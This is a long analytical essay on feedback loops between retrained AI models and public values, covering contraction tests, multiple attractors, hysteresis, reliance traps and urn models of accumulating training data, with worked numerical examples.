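The public learns from several developers' models, and each developer retrains on data that all of them have influenced. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) extends the test to this case with a table of numbers called the *reflexivity matrix*. The entry in row i and column j is an upper bound on how far developer i's retrained model can move per unit change in developer j's released model. Like ρ, each entry is a ratio. It is how much the change disturbs developer i's training, divided by how firmly that training holds the model in place.

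The test uses the matrix's *spectral radius*. This is the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks per round in the long run, assuming every effect is as strong as its limit allows. If the spectral radius is below 1, retraining by all developers together is a contraction under suitably weighted distances, so the system has one equilibrium. With a single developer, the matrix has only one entry, which is its spectral radius, and the test reduces to the condition of Perdomo and colleagues.

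Suppose two developers each have an effect of 0.3 on their own next model and 0.5 on the other's. If both models are one point too favourable to A, each can be at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points off after the next round. The spectral radius is 0.8, which guarantees one equilibrium. If the cross-effects are 0.8 instead, the spectral radius is 1.1 and there is no guarantee. A regulator who tested the developers one at a time would miss this problem, because each developer's effect on its own next model is only 0.3, well below 1.

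Influence that runs mostly in one direction does much less harm, because amplification requires a return path. When two developers have the same self-effect, the spectral radius is that self-effect plus the square root of the product of the two cross-effects. Suppose each has a self-effect of 0.3, and a large developer affects a small one with strength 2, while the small one affects the large one with strength only 0.05. The spectral radius is then 0.3 + 0.316 = 0.616, well below 1. A one-point error by the large developer can still put the small one two points off in the next round, before both errors fade.

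Earlier tests for several learners lost this information by combining all the effects into one number. Mahrous and Di Pietro use simple quadratic models to compare their matrix test with an older one by Narang and colleagues. For four developers in a ring, where each affects only the next with strength 0.6, the matrix test gives 0.6 and the older test gives 1.2.

A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can again restore the guarantee. In the case where the spectral radius was 1.1, if each training objective has a curvature of 1, a penalty of strength 0.2 lowers the radius to 0.92. The penalty generally moves the equilibrium too, so a developer who passes the test this way partly chooses the outcome by choosing the reference. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, also warn that such extra penalties can eliminate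 the meaningful equilibria.

The matrix would be hard to measure because each entry describes how one company's training would have responded if another company had released a different model, and an outside event, such as an election, could change both at once. Mahrous and Di Pietro treat this as an open problem in causal inference and leave testing whether estimated values predict instability in real systems to future work.

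### What it means to fail the test

A loop can fail the test and still have one attractor. In the example loop, with a = 2 and b = 0.2 as before, setting k = 0.10 and s = 0.6 gives a steepest slope of 1.08, so the map is not a contraction. Yet the curve crosses the diagonal only once, at 0.832, and the loop converges there from every starting point. If the anchor is evenly split instead, the steepest slope is still 1.08, but there are two attractors, at 0.233 and 0.767. The test can't distinguish these cases because the steepest slope doesn't depend on the anchor's position.

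With s = 0.6, the curve comes within a quarter of a percentage point of the diagonal near x = 0.35 but does not touch it there. A public that starts at 0.2 takes about 67 rounds to reach 0.5 and spends more than half of them between 0.3 and 0.4. A hundred rounds taken together as one step does form a contraction, so Banach's theorem applies to this loop. But checking this requires knowing the whole curve, which is already enough to count its crossings with the diagonal.

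*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more general reason why failing the contraction condition does not prove that there are several attractors. Hardt assumes that some part of what the model predicts, however small, does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item. With suitable regularisation (penalties that restrain the parameters), retraining then converges to the direction of this "stable signal", even if the model's influence is arbitrarily large by comparison. Not every fixed signal is enough, however. With k = 0.05 and s = 0.6, the example loop has an anchor that clearly favours A, but it still has attractors at 0.148 and 0.909. Hardt's proof must therefore also depend on the form of the regularisation and of the model's influence.

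The loop may also have a single equilibrium that it never reaches. Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a linear system with exactly one equilibrium, where any deviation along one direction grows each round. Their models can take any value, so the deviation can grow forever. Shares of a public must stay between 0 and 1, so the growth must stop, and the loop may end up at either extreme, depending on which side of the equilibrium it started.

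Other loops that fail the test cycle. In a second example by Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is a straight line with no curvature, so γ is 0. The only stable model is 0. From any other start, retraining makes the model alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people respond to it, because minimizing a loss without curvature sends the model to one end of its range.

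Human preferences can produce cycles in a different way. A majority may prefer answer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that repeated preference training can then make the model oscillate if the updates are aggressive and the comparisons come mostly from the current model's own outputs. When preferences put the answers in a clear order, the same conditions can drive the model to an extreme.

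A loop may also have no stable model. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in the 1950s that a prediction can come true after publication as long as the response to it is continuous. In one dimension, if we plot the outcome against the prediction in a square, a continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction. If people act on thresholds, the curve has a jump and can miss the diagonal.

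A third example by Perdomo and colleagues can be retold as a dispute about values. Suppose campaigners for value B win over the entire public whenever the model favours A in at least half of its answers, and everyone returns to A when it doesn't. A model fitted to a public that all holds A will favour A, which turns everyone to B. The next model will favour B, which turns everyone back to A. Retraining alternates between the two forever, and no model fits the public it produces.

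Real decisions often involve such jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating was just below a cutoff were much more likely to graduate than students just above it. This happened because schools often assign extra help to students below the cutoff. It is less clear whether people change their values in jumps. If people have different thresholds, the public as a whole could respond smoothly even if each person does not.

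### Searching for a stable model, and settling for a mixture

When ρ is finite, a stable model exists under mild assumptions, but it may be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues show that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is also PPAD-complete.

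The result holds even if the loss is a squared error and the data respond linearly to the model. The difficulty then comes from the limits on the parameters' range. Without them, one could find the stable model by solving linear equations. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs exponentially many retrainings. This includes an actual feedback loop, which in these cases would not settle at a stable model in any practical number of rounds.

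Neither result determines how many stable models there are, because a problem with one solution can be harder to solve than a problem with several. The example loop has three fixed points at k = 0.05, and they are easy to find by following the curve. The worst cases need many parameters, and nobody has shown that loops between AI models and public values resemble them.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Each time, people respond to the model that was drawn. The mixture's loss is the average of its models' losses, each measured on the data that the model itself produces. The mixture is *stable* if no single model would have a lower average loss on all those data combined. A developer can build such a mixture by running any *no-regret* method and combining all the models it produces in equal proportions. A no-regret method updates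 the model repeatedly, so that the average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, so it covers thresholds and strong influence.

The claim that stable mixtures always exist needs qualifying. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), proves that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), there are mixtures as close to stable as one likes, though sometimes none is exactly stable. Without convexity, even approximately stable mixtures can fail to exist. The losses of large neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

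The existence of a stable mixture doesn't show that society has one value outcome. In the threshold example, a developer could switch at random between a model that favours A in 50% of its answers and one that favours A in 49%. The mixture's average squared error is 0.255, compared with 0.250 for the best single replacement, so it is nearly stable, and raising the 49% towards 50% brings it closer to stability. But the whole public holds B under one model and A under the other, even though the models hardly differ.

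Mixtures can also combine separate attractors. If two models are each the best fit to the public they create, no single replacement can do better on average across those two publics, so a coin toss between the models is a stable mixture. This holds for the example loop with attractors at 0.118 and 0.882. A loop with a stable mixture may therefore have one attractor, several or none, because the mixture's stability is an average over possible publics, while an actual public goes through only one sequence of models.

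This ambiguity disappears below the contraction threshold. For a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture, Farina and Perdomo prove that if ρ is at most 1, a single model with the average of the mixture's parameters is also stable. If ρ is below 1, it is the only stable model. If ρ is exactly 1, there can be others, as on a line of neutral fixed points. When there are two attractors, averaging can be misleading. For example, the average of attractors at 0.118 and 0.882 is 0.5, which is the boundary between their basins.

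## How several attractors appear and why they are hard to leave

A loop that fails the contraction test can still have a single attractor, so the only way to tell whether it has one or several is to find its fixed points. For a loop with one variable, this takes little more than algebra, which also shows how a second attractor appears as conditions change and how far conditions must move back before it disappears.

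### Counting the fixed points

One solves F(x) = x to find the fixed points, computes the slope of F at each one, and repeats both steps for different values of one parameter. A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of the fixed points as that parameter crosses a threshold.

In the example loop with a = 2 and an evenly split anchor, x = 0.5 is always a solution. Any others are at

x = ½ ± ½ √( 2b / (b + k/(1 − k)) − 1 )

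The two attractors exist only if the number under the square root is positive. With b = 0.2 and k = 0.05, that number is 0.4/0.2526 − 1 = 0.583, and the formula gives attractors at 0.118 and 0.882.

A loop map can be curved and still have only one attractor. The contraction test rules out a second one if the slope stays below 1 everywhere. At k = 0.20, for instance, the example loop is still S-shaped, but its slope never exceeds 0.96.

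A slope above 1 doesn't guarantee a second attractor. For example, a model with a = 0.5 understates majorities. Without an anchor, its curve is extremely steep near 0 and 1, but every public that isn't already unanimous moves towards an even split. A second attractor depends on the steep stretch carrying the curve from below the diagonal to above it.

### The threshold for a second attractor

Rewriting the slope at x = 0.5 from the contraction test separates the anchor's effect from the model's:

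(1 − k)(1 − b + ab) = (1 − k)(1 + b(a − 1))

The factor 1 + b(a − 1) is the amount by which the model enlarges a narrow majority in one round, before the anchor shrinks it again. The two effects cancel when the slope is 1, which happens at

k = b(a − 1) / (1 + b(a − 1))

For a = 2 and b = 0.2, this gives a threshold of 1/6, the same as the contraction test. When the anchor weight is below 1/6, the even split is unstable and the loop has an attractor on each side of it. The table shows how the attractors move apart as the anchor weakens.

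| Anchor weight k | Slope at 0.5 | Attractors | Slope at the attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.233 and 0.767 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.118 and 0.882 | 0.82 |

Reliance and sharpening affect the threshold only through the product b(a − 1), so halving b while raising a from 2 to 3 leaves the threshold unchanged. With the anchor fixed at k = 0.05, the loop has two attractors whenever b is above 0.053 if a = 2, or whenever a is above 1.26 if b = 0.2. When the anchor is weak, even mild sharpening can therefore produce two attractors.

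In the linear loop, the refresh rate determined how much weight the first model carried in the final outcome. Here, updating the model more slowly changes neither the fixed points nor the threshold, because at any fixed point the model has had time to catch up with the public. It can still affect which attractor the loop reaches, since the public may move towards the model's old values before the model changes.

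### Gradual splitting and sudden jumps

When the anchor is evenly split, the two new attractors emerge from the old one at 0.5 and move apart as k falls below the threshold. The public moves away from 0.5 continuously, though quickly. At k = 0.16, just below the threshold, the attractors are already at 0.422 and 0.578. Mathematicians call this a *pitchfork* bifurcation because a graph of the fixed points against k looks like a fork. The change is reversible, so if k falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and then returns to 0.20, the public drifts back to 0.5.

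A pitchfork requires perfect symmetry between A and B, which no real question is likely to have. If the anchor leans slightly towards A, with s = 0.6, the loop has one attractor at k = 0.10, located at 0.832. As k falls, this attractor moves smoothly upwards. When k reaches about 0.091, a new pair of fixed points appears near 0.34, far from where the public is. As k falls further, the two points separate, and the lower one becomes an attractor while the upper one becomes the boundary between the two basins. This is a *fold* bifurcation, in which an attractor and a boundary appear together, or meet and vanish.

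If public support for A were near 84%, it would barely change when the fold happens, because the attractor there barely moves. Even close tracking of public opinion would therefore give no sign that a second outcome had become possible. But if the public had settled at the other attractor and k rose again, that attractor would vanish at k = 0.091, and support for A would climb from about 34% to about 84%.

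### Hysteresis: leaving one attractor and returning to it

The anchor's position s can change as well as its weight. Suppose independent experience starts to favour B, for example because of a series of court cases in which following patients' stated wishes turned out badly. The table shows how a public that starts on the A side responds as s changes, with k fixed at 0.05. The public has time to settle after each change.

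| Step | Anchor's share for A, s | Public's share for A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.882 |
| Anchor moves towards B | 0.30 | 0.816 |
| | 0.20 | 0.765 |
| | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| Anchor moves back towards A | 0.20 | 0.043 |
| | 0.50 | 0.118 |
| | 0.80 | 0.235 |
| | 0.90 | 0.979 |

At s = 0.20, the outside evidence favours B by four to one, but more than three quarters of the public still holds A. If the anchor shifts slightly further towards B, that majority collapses. Returning the anchor to 0.20, or even to 0.50, does not restore it. This is called *hysteresis*, which means that a change remains after its cause has returned to the value at which the change happened.

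The exact limits are the values of s for which some profile x satisfies F(x) = x and the slope of F there is 1. At k = 0.05, the slope is 1 at x = 0.697 and x = 0.303. Solving F(x) = x for s at these values gives 0.15 and 0.85. So a public settled on A leaves it only when s falls to about 0.15, and returns only when s rises to about 0.85. At k = 0.10, the limits are about 0.42 and 0.58. At k = 0.15, they are 0.494 and 0.506, so close together that hysteresis would hardly matter.

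A majority that seems stable may already be easier to overturn. At s = 0.50, the boundary between the basins is 38 percentage points below the A attractor. At s = 0.20, it is only 14 points below, although support for A has fallen by 12 points. A campaign or a flawed model release that the public would have recovered from earlier could now push support for A below the boundary.

The public also takes time to leave A after s crosses the limit. If s drops abruptly from 0.50 to 0.10, the public's share for A takes nearly 70 rounds to fall from 0.882 to 0.5, and it spends more than 50 of them between 0.8 and 0.6. The A attractor no longer exists, but the curve is so close to the diagonal in that range that the share hardly changes each round. If s returns to 0.50 before the share drops below one half, the public goes back to A. Hysteresis therefore depends on how long a disturbance lasts as well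 as how large it is.

If the anchor is weak enough, which in the example means k below about 0.04, no change in its position can overturn the majority. At k = 0.03, 83% of the public would continue to hold A even if everyone who formed a view from the anchor chose B. Overturning the majority then requires changing k, a or b, or changing the public's views directly. Restoring the influence of outside evidence would mean giving it more weight in each round, because making it more one-sided would not overturn the majority.

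### The same threshold in a theory of social pressure

Economists found this pattern long before anyone trained language models on human judgements. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, study people who choose between two options and prefer to choose what others choose. Three things influence each person: a private incentive h, which favours A when positive; a social incentive J multiplied by the average choice; and personal reasons that vary randomly. The average choice m is 1 if everyone chooses A and −1 if everyone chooses B. In equilibrium it satisfies

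m = tanh(βh + βJm)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero, and β is large when the random personal reasons vary little. With no private incentive, the right-hand side has a slope of βJ at m = 0, so βJ corresponds to (1 − k)(1 + b(a − 1)) in the example loop. The even split is the only equilibrium when βJ is below 1, but when βJ is above 1 it becomes unstable and has a stable equilibrium on each side.

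The private incentive, h, corresponds to the anchor's lean. When social pressure is above the threshold, three equilibria exist until h reaches a limit, beyond which only the one it favours remains. At βJ = 2, the equation implies that a majority for B can persist until the private incentive is strong enough that 74% of people would choose A without social pressure. People in this model would on average be happier in the A equilibrium, because private and social incentives would then both favour A, but no one gains by switching alone.

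Brock and Durlauf's model has the same mathematics as the example loop but assumes different motives. People in their model know what others do and want to match it, while people in the loop may not care about agreement and may only trust an adviser whose answers exaggerate what the majority thinks. The threshold does not show which mechanism is at work, so an observer who saw two communities settle on opposite values could not attribute this to the AI model without also measuring ordinary conformity.

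Some empirical evidence suggests that ordinary conformity can produce several equilibria. In *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, Bisin, Moro and Topa fit a model of social interactions to data on teenage smoking. They find strong interaction effects within schools and within smaller networks of friends, and report that multiple equilibria are pervasive. However, they infer these equilibria from the estimated model and did not observe the same school settle at two different smoking rates under the same conditions. Smoking is also addictive and visible to peers, so the finding is only loosely relevant to opinions about end-of-life care.

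### Learning from one teacher or from many

Language change is a closer parallel, because each generation learns from the output of the last. Early models assumed that each learner has one teacher. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) shows that adding teachers can change the number of stable outcomes.

Smith's learners hear a few utterances and must decide which of two grammars produced them. Before hearing anything, they give the first grammar a probability of 0.6, called their *prior*. Speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. Learners update the prior using Bayes' rule and then pick a grammar at random, weighted by the resulting probabilities.

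If every learner has one teacher, the next generation's share for the first grammar is a weighted average of the chance of picking it after hearing a speaker of that grammar and the chance after hearing a speaker of the other. The weights are the current shares of the two grammars, so the map from one generation's share to the next is linear. Its only fixed point is 0.6, so the population ends up reflecting the learners' prior whatever it spoke at the start. With three utterances per learner, Smith's equations imply that the gap between the share and 0.6 shrinks by about 3% per generation and halves roughly every 24 generations.

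The result changes if each of the three utterances comes from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. The share of speakers using the first grammar then settles at 98% if it starts above about 44.65%, and at about 3% if it starts lower, even though every learner still has a prior that favours the first grammar.

The learners amplify the majority because they assume that all their utterances come from a single grammar. Suppose two utterances fit the first grammar and one fits the second. A learner who knew they came from several people might conclude that about two thirds of those people used the first grammar. Smith's learner has to treat any utterance that doesn't fit the chosen grammar as a mistake, so the first grammar requires one mistake and the second requires two. Since a correct utterance is 19 times as likely as a mistake, the evidence favours the first grammar by 19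 to 1. With the prior included, the first grammar has a probability of 97%. The slope of the resulting map is about 1.27 at the boundary between the two basins.

Learning from several speakers isn't enough to produce several attractors. When Smith's learners hear only two utterances, each from a random speaker, the map is a quadratic curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it crosses the diagonal only once. The population therefore has one attractor, at 82% for the first grammar when the prior is 0.6. A second attractor appears with three utterances, because a majority of the sample can then outweigh the prior.

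The prior matters less when learners hear more utterances. From an equal start with three utterances, the first grammar reaches 97.8% if learners give it a prior probability of 0.51, and 99.3% if they give it 0.9. In a larger version of the model with 27 grammars, one grammar dominates only when learners hear more than about six utterances. Some grammars with a high prior probability end up rarer than others with a low one. Smith attributes this largely to competition among the likeliest grammars, combined with moderately likely grammars being tied to the likeliest ones they overlap with. Smith concludes that one cannot safely infer learners' biases from the languages a population ends up speaking.

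Other work supports the general contrast. Niyogi and Berwick (2009), in *The proper treatment of language acquisition and change in a population setting*, show that learning from one source allows only linear dynamics, while learning from several sources can produce bifurcations and several equilibria. They also report that the model with several sources fits historical data on Middle English better. Dediu (2009) finds that, with one teacher, it matters greatly whether learners choose grammars in proportion to their probability or always choose the most probable one. This difference disappears in more complex populations.

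But how learners use a mixed sample also matters. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (Kirby and Sonderegger, 2015) models a vowel whose pronunciation varies along a continuous scale. Speech habits push the vowel a small distance in one direction each generation. Learners with no prior estimate the average of what they hear. The population's mean pronunciation then shifts by the same distance every generation, whether learners have one teacher or many, because they average in both cases. If the push is zero, the mean stays wherever it started, so the possible means form a line of neutral fixed points.

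Adding teachers to Kirby and Sonderegger's naive model changes only the variety among speakers, which grows without limit when each learner has one teacher but settles at a stable level when each has two or more. The population can be stable under some conditions and change abruptly under others only if learners also have a bias towards existing categories that resists the push. With two or more teachers, the transition between stability and change is then sudden, as in many recorded sound changes. A fold produces a sudden transition, but a sudden transition alone does not show that two stable pronunciations exist under the same conditions.

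The number of people in an AI model's training data is therefore a poor guide to the number of attractors. A model trained on millions of people could reproduce their disagreement, as the example loop does at a = 1, or it could treat the minority's answers as errors around one correct answer, as Smith's learner does. Smith suggests that the one-teacher result might return if learners recognise that their data come from different people. In a related approach, described in an abstract reproduced by the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Burkett and Griffiths let learners with several teachers acquire several languages. In a loop between AI and public values, the corresponding choice is whether training treats disagreement between raters as noise or as something to learn.

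### When reliance itself changes

All the calculations so far hold reliance constant. Two recent models of human dependence on AI show what difference this assumption makes, although neither includes values.

In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) model human cognitive capacity, the quality of shared data and the capability of AI models. A fixed parameter, u, between 0 and 1, represents how much of their thinking people hand over to AI. Their simulations show three regimes: joint growth, a balanced equilibrium, and a decline in human capacity and data quality. They also state that at a critical value of u, the healthy equilibrium loses stability in a transcritical bifurcation, where two fixed points meet and exchange stability.

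Wu and colleagues do not prove this, and their equations rule it out. With the relations they use in the simulations, every equation is linear once u is fixed. Solving them gives exactly one fixed point for each u above 0, and that point is always stable because all the coefficients are positive. Without outside support such as education, human capacity settles at a level proportional to (1 − u)/u. This level falls steeply but smoothly, from 4 units at u = 0.2 to 1 unit at 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.8. The critical value that Wu and colleagues mark is where the slope of the data-quality curve changes most.

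Their three regimes therefore come from three sets of parameter values, not from three starting points under the same conditions. This matters for policy because the model can describe serious damage but not damage that remains after its cause is removed. If u rose and later returned to its old value, human capacity, data quality and model capability would also return to their old levels.

Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* produces a lasting trap by letting reliance change. The model divides people into those who mainly seek support from other people, casual AI users, and dependent AI users. It also tracks *relational capital*, the availability of trusted and satisfying human support. AI users encourage others to start. AI use erodes relational capital, and contact between people rebuilds it. When relational capital is low, people adopt AI faster and dependent users find it harder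 to stop.

Wang borrows a measure from epidemiology, the number of new users that one user brings in while using AI. With the values in Wang's main example, one user brings in 0.85 others when relational capital is intact, so a small group of users eventually disappears. If relational capital were held at zero, the figure would be 13.4. A population can recover from a small increase in AI use but not from one large enough to damage its relationships first.

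The numerical solution has two attractors under the same conditions. In one, nobody uses AI for support and relational capital is at its maximum of 1. In the other, 48% of people are dependent users, 26% are casual users, and relational capital is 0.29. An unstable fixed point, with 9% dependent users, 12% casual users, and relational capital at 0.83, lies on the boundary between the two basins of attraction. Because the model has three variables, this boundary is a surface, so no single level of AI use separates recovery from collapse.

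Wang then varies the baseline pressure to adopt AI. The state without AI use remains stable until each user brings in one other, but the trap already exists when that number is about 0.69. This is a *backward bifurcation*. In the more common forward kind, a state with some AI use would appear only above 1 and would begin with very few users. Here the unstable fixed point extends back below 1 and meets the trap in a fold at 0.69. If adoption pressure slowly rose until the number passed 1, reliance would jump to a high level. It would drop back only if pressure fell about 31% below the level at which the jump happened.

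Wang derives an exact condition for the backward bifurcation. When relationships erode and recover at equal rates and casual users quickly become dependent, the condition is that the extra adoption pressure in a population with no relational capital exceeds the rate at which dependent users stop without help. Wang proves that if this condition holds, an unstable fixed point exists near the threshold. Wang shows the stable trap only numerically, for particular parameter values that are not estimated from data.

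Wang also proves that no trap can exist if each user brings in at most one other person even when relational capital is zero. This condition is much stricter than necessary. In the example, meeting it would require cutting total adoption pressure in that degraded state by more than 90%, but a much smaller cut removes the trap. Contact between groups can also let AI use spread from a small start, even when each group would recover alone. In a network of 30 such groups, modest links raise the effective number of people each user brings in from 0.85 to 1.13.

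This kind of reliance is about where people look for support, and someone could depend heavily on an AI companion without adopting its views. But if reliance on advice behaved similarly, it would give the value loop a second source of hysteresis. Suppose reliance b could settle at either 0.03 or 0.20 under the same conditions, while the example loop kept a = 2, k = 0.05 and an evenly split anchor. At 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.053, the public's only attractor would be 0.5. At 0.20, the attractors would be 0.118 and 0.882.

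A temporary promotion that pushed reliance to its upper level would then give a society two possible value outcomes instead of one. Ending the promotion would not reverse this, because reliance would stay high. Changing the model's answers or supplying more balanced information might then do little, but helping people return to other sources of advice could bring b below the threshold and remove the second attractor.

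## How chance and accumulated data select the outcome

In the calculations so far, the loop map and the starting profile determined the outcome. But real training data are a finite sample of what people write, and two samples from the same public will differ slightly. These differences may fade, persist or determine which of two attractors the loop reaches, depending on the shape of the loop map and whether the developer keeps old data.

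### A training corpus as a Pólya urn

The simplest model of accumulating data is an *urn process*, a random process in which the probabilities for the next item's type depend on each type's share of the items already collected. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, trace urn processes to a 1923 paper by Pólya and Eggenberger. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this without end.

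If the urn is a training corpus, each ball is a text that expresses value A or value B. The model expresses the two values in exactly the same proportions as the corpus. A reader adopts the view in one of the model's answers, and the developer adds the reader's next text to the corpus. The probability that this text expresses A therefore equals A's current share of the corpus.

The share settles because each new text is a smaller fraction of the corpus. The hundredth text can move the share by at most one percentage point, and the ten-thousandth by at most a hundredth of a point. But nothing pulls the share towards any particular level, so where it settles is random. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows that if a corpus starts with n texts for A and m for B, the limit follows the Beta(n, m) distribution. If the corpus starts with one text for each, every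 level is equally likely, so the share has a 25% chance of settling above 0.75. With ten for each, that chance is only about 0.9%.

The mix of values in a corpus that starts with millions of independent texts would therefore barely change. Chance matters more if texts arrive in blocks that share a view, for example because they all copy the same source. If the corpus starts with ten million texts for each value and every draw adds a million identical ones, the limiting share of each value has the same distribution as if the corpus had started with ten texts for each value and every draw had added one.

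In a Pólya urn, the probability of a sequence depends on how many times each value appears but not on the order. Starting with one A and one B, the sequence A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and B, A, A has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain that such a sequence has the same probabilities as one produced by picking A's share at random once and then drawing every item independently using that share. So nobody can tell from a single corpus, however large, whether its writers copied one another or independently favoured A at a constant rate.

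This ambiguity arises only with exact copying. *Exchangeable Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1985) shows that no other urn in a general class has this property, apart from trivial cases in which the draws are independent or all the same. If the model exaggerates majorities, the order of the texts does carry information about the feedback.

### When the model doesn't copy exactly

Suppose now that the next text expresses A with probability F(x), where F is any loop map. If the corpus holds N texts, the next one changes A's share by an average of (F(x) − x)/(N + 1). The share therefore moves, on average, in the same direction as in the original loop, but in smaller steps as the corpus grows.

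The share still reaches a fixed point even though its steps shrink. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so even a weak pull eventually has its full effect. But the variances of the random errors shrink like 1/N² and have a finite sum, so the errors still to come eventually become negligible.

Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, prove that if F is continuous, the share converges with probability 1 to one of F's fixed points. If F also stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive probability of converging to any fixed point where the slope is below 1 and zero probability of converging to any where the slope is above 1. The share can therefore settle only where the curve crosses the diagonal from above. Arthur and his two co-authors extend the convergence result to more than two values and to rules that change over time,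 if those rules approach a fixed rule quickly enough.

A separate rule applies where the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, as happens exactly at a fold. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* shows that whether a corpus can settle at such a point depends on how steeply the curve approaches it. A corpus can settle at a smooth touch like the one in the example loop, because the pull there is so weak that the random errors die out before they can carry the share past.

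The outcome depends on the strength of reinforcement. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) describes a recommender system with one user and two items, in which the number of past clicks on each item, raised to some power, determines how likely it is to be clicked next. With a power below 1 (sublinear reinforcement), the two items end up with equal shares of the clicks. With a power of exactly 1, the system is a Pólya urn, and the shares converge to a random limit. With a power above 1 (superlinear reinforcement), one item eventually receives every click.

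The same happens in a corpus if every new text copies the output of a model with a = 2 and nothing enters from outside. If the corpus starts with one text for each value, there is a 54% chance that all later texts repeat the value of the first new one. With a reliance of 0.2, the losing value's share tends to zero more gradually, but texts that express it keep appearing, and their number grows roughly as N to the power 0.8.

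An anchor prevents either value from disappearing, and with exact copying even a tiny anchor makes the limit fixed instead of random. Pemantle discusses an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour after each draw. The share of each colour converges to one half from every start. On average, the urn behaves like the example loop with a = 1, an evenly split anchor and k of about 0.002. But the pull towards one half is so weak that the urn must grow by a factor of around 10¹⁵⁰ for a typical gap between the share and one half to halve, so the early draws would determine the composition of any urn that could exist.

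Curved rules need a stronger anchor, as they do without chance. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) analyses a model in which each customer looks at a sample of earlier customers, then buys the majority's choice with probability p and the other product otherwise. At p = 1, one company almost surely gains a monopoly. For samples of three, Franchini gives a threshold of p = 5/6, below which the market settles at an even split. At p = 0.9, the leading product settles at 85%. Customers who go against their sample have the same effect as an evenly split anchor of weight 2(1 − p), so the threshold is equivalent to an anchor weight of one third.

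### How early texts decide between the attractors

In a growing corpus, the example loop keeps its attractors at 0.118 and 0.882, but the starting share no longer determines which one it reaches. Without chance, a start at 55% for A always leads to 0.882. In the urn, F ranges from 0.025 to 0.975, so a run of unlikely texts can carry the share across 0.5, and both attractors are possible from any start. The table gives approximate probabilities of reaching the less likely one.

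| Texts at the start | Chance of ending at 0.118 |
|---|---|
| 11 for A, 9 for B | about 30% |
| 55 for A, 45 for B | about 13% |
| 550 for A, 450 for B | below 0.1% |

Every row has the same starting share, but how much chance matters also depends on how many independent texts that share is based on.

A's share becomes harder to change as the corpus grows. If the share is 0.882, reducing it to one half requires adding 76 texts for B for every 100 already in the corpus. That means about 760 new texts for a corpus of a thousand, but about 760 million for a corpus of a billion.

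The approach to the attractor slows down too. In the original loop, A's share rose from 60% to 76% in ten rounds. A growing corpus must become about 20,000 times larger to produce the same rise, and once the share is close to 88.2%, the corpus must grow about fiftyfold to halve the remaining gap. If the developer adds the same number of texts every year, the share will seem to stop changing well before it reaches an attractor. If the corpus instead doubles with every generation of models, it grows 20,000-fold in only about 14 generations, so the loop keeps moving at a steady pace while the random errors fade.

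A large corpus whose share lies between the two attractors is therefore weak evidence against the existence of those attractors. *Large deviations for generalized Pólya urns with nonbinary increments* (Franchini, 2025) proves that shares outside the range of the fixed points become exponentially unlikely as an urn grows, but shares inside it do not. In the example loop, a share of 0.60 in a huge corpus would be unremarkable, but a share of 0.95 would be strong evidence that the assumed curve is wrong.

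### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The best-known argument that early accidents can select a lasting outcome comes from economics. Brian Arthur set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) and developed it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adopter's payoff from a technology also rises with the number of people who already use it.

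Suppose an adopter's own preference for technology A or B is worth as much as ten earlier adoptions. As long as neither technology leads by more than ten, all adopters follow their own preferences, and the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once one technology leads by eleven, everyone chooses it, so the lead only grows. Starting from a tie, reaching that point takes 121 adoptions on average. If A is already five ahead, it has a 73% chance of winning. If the people who prefer A feel twice as strongly as those who prefer B, A wins about two thirds of the time, so stronger preferences improve a technology's chances but don't guarantee that it wins.

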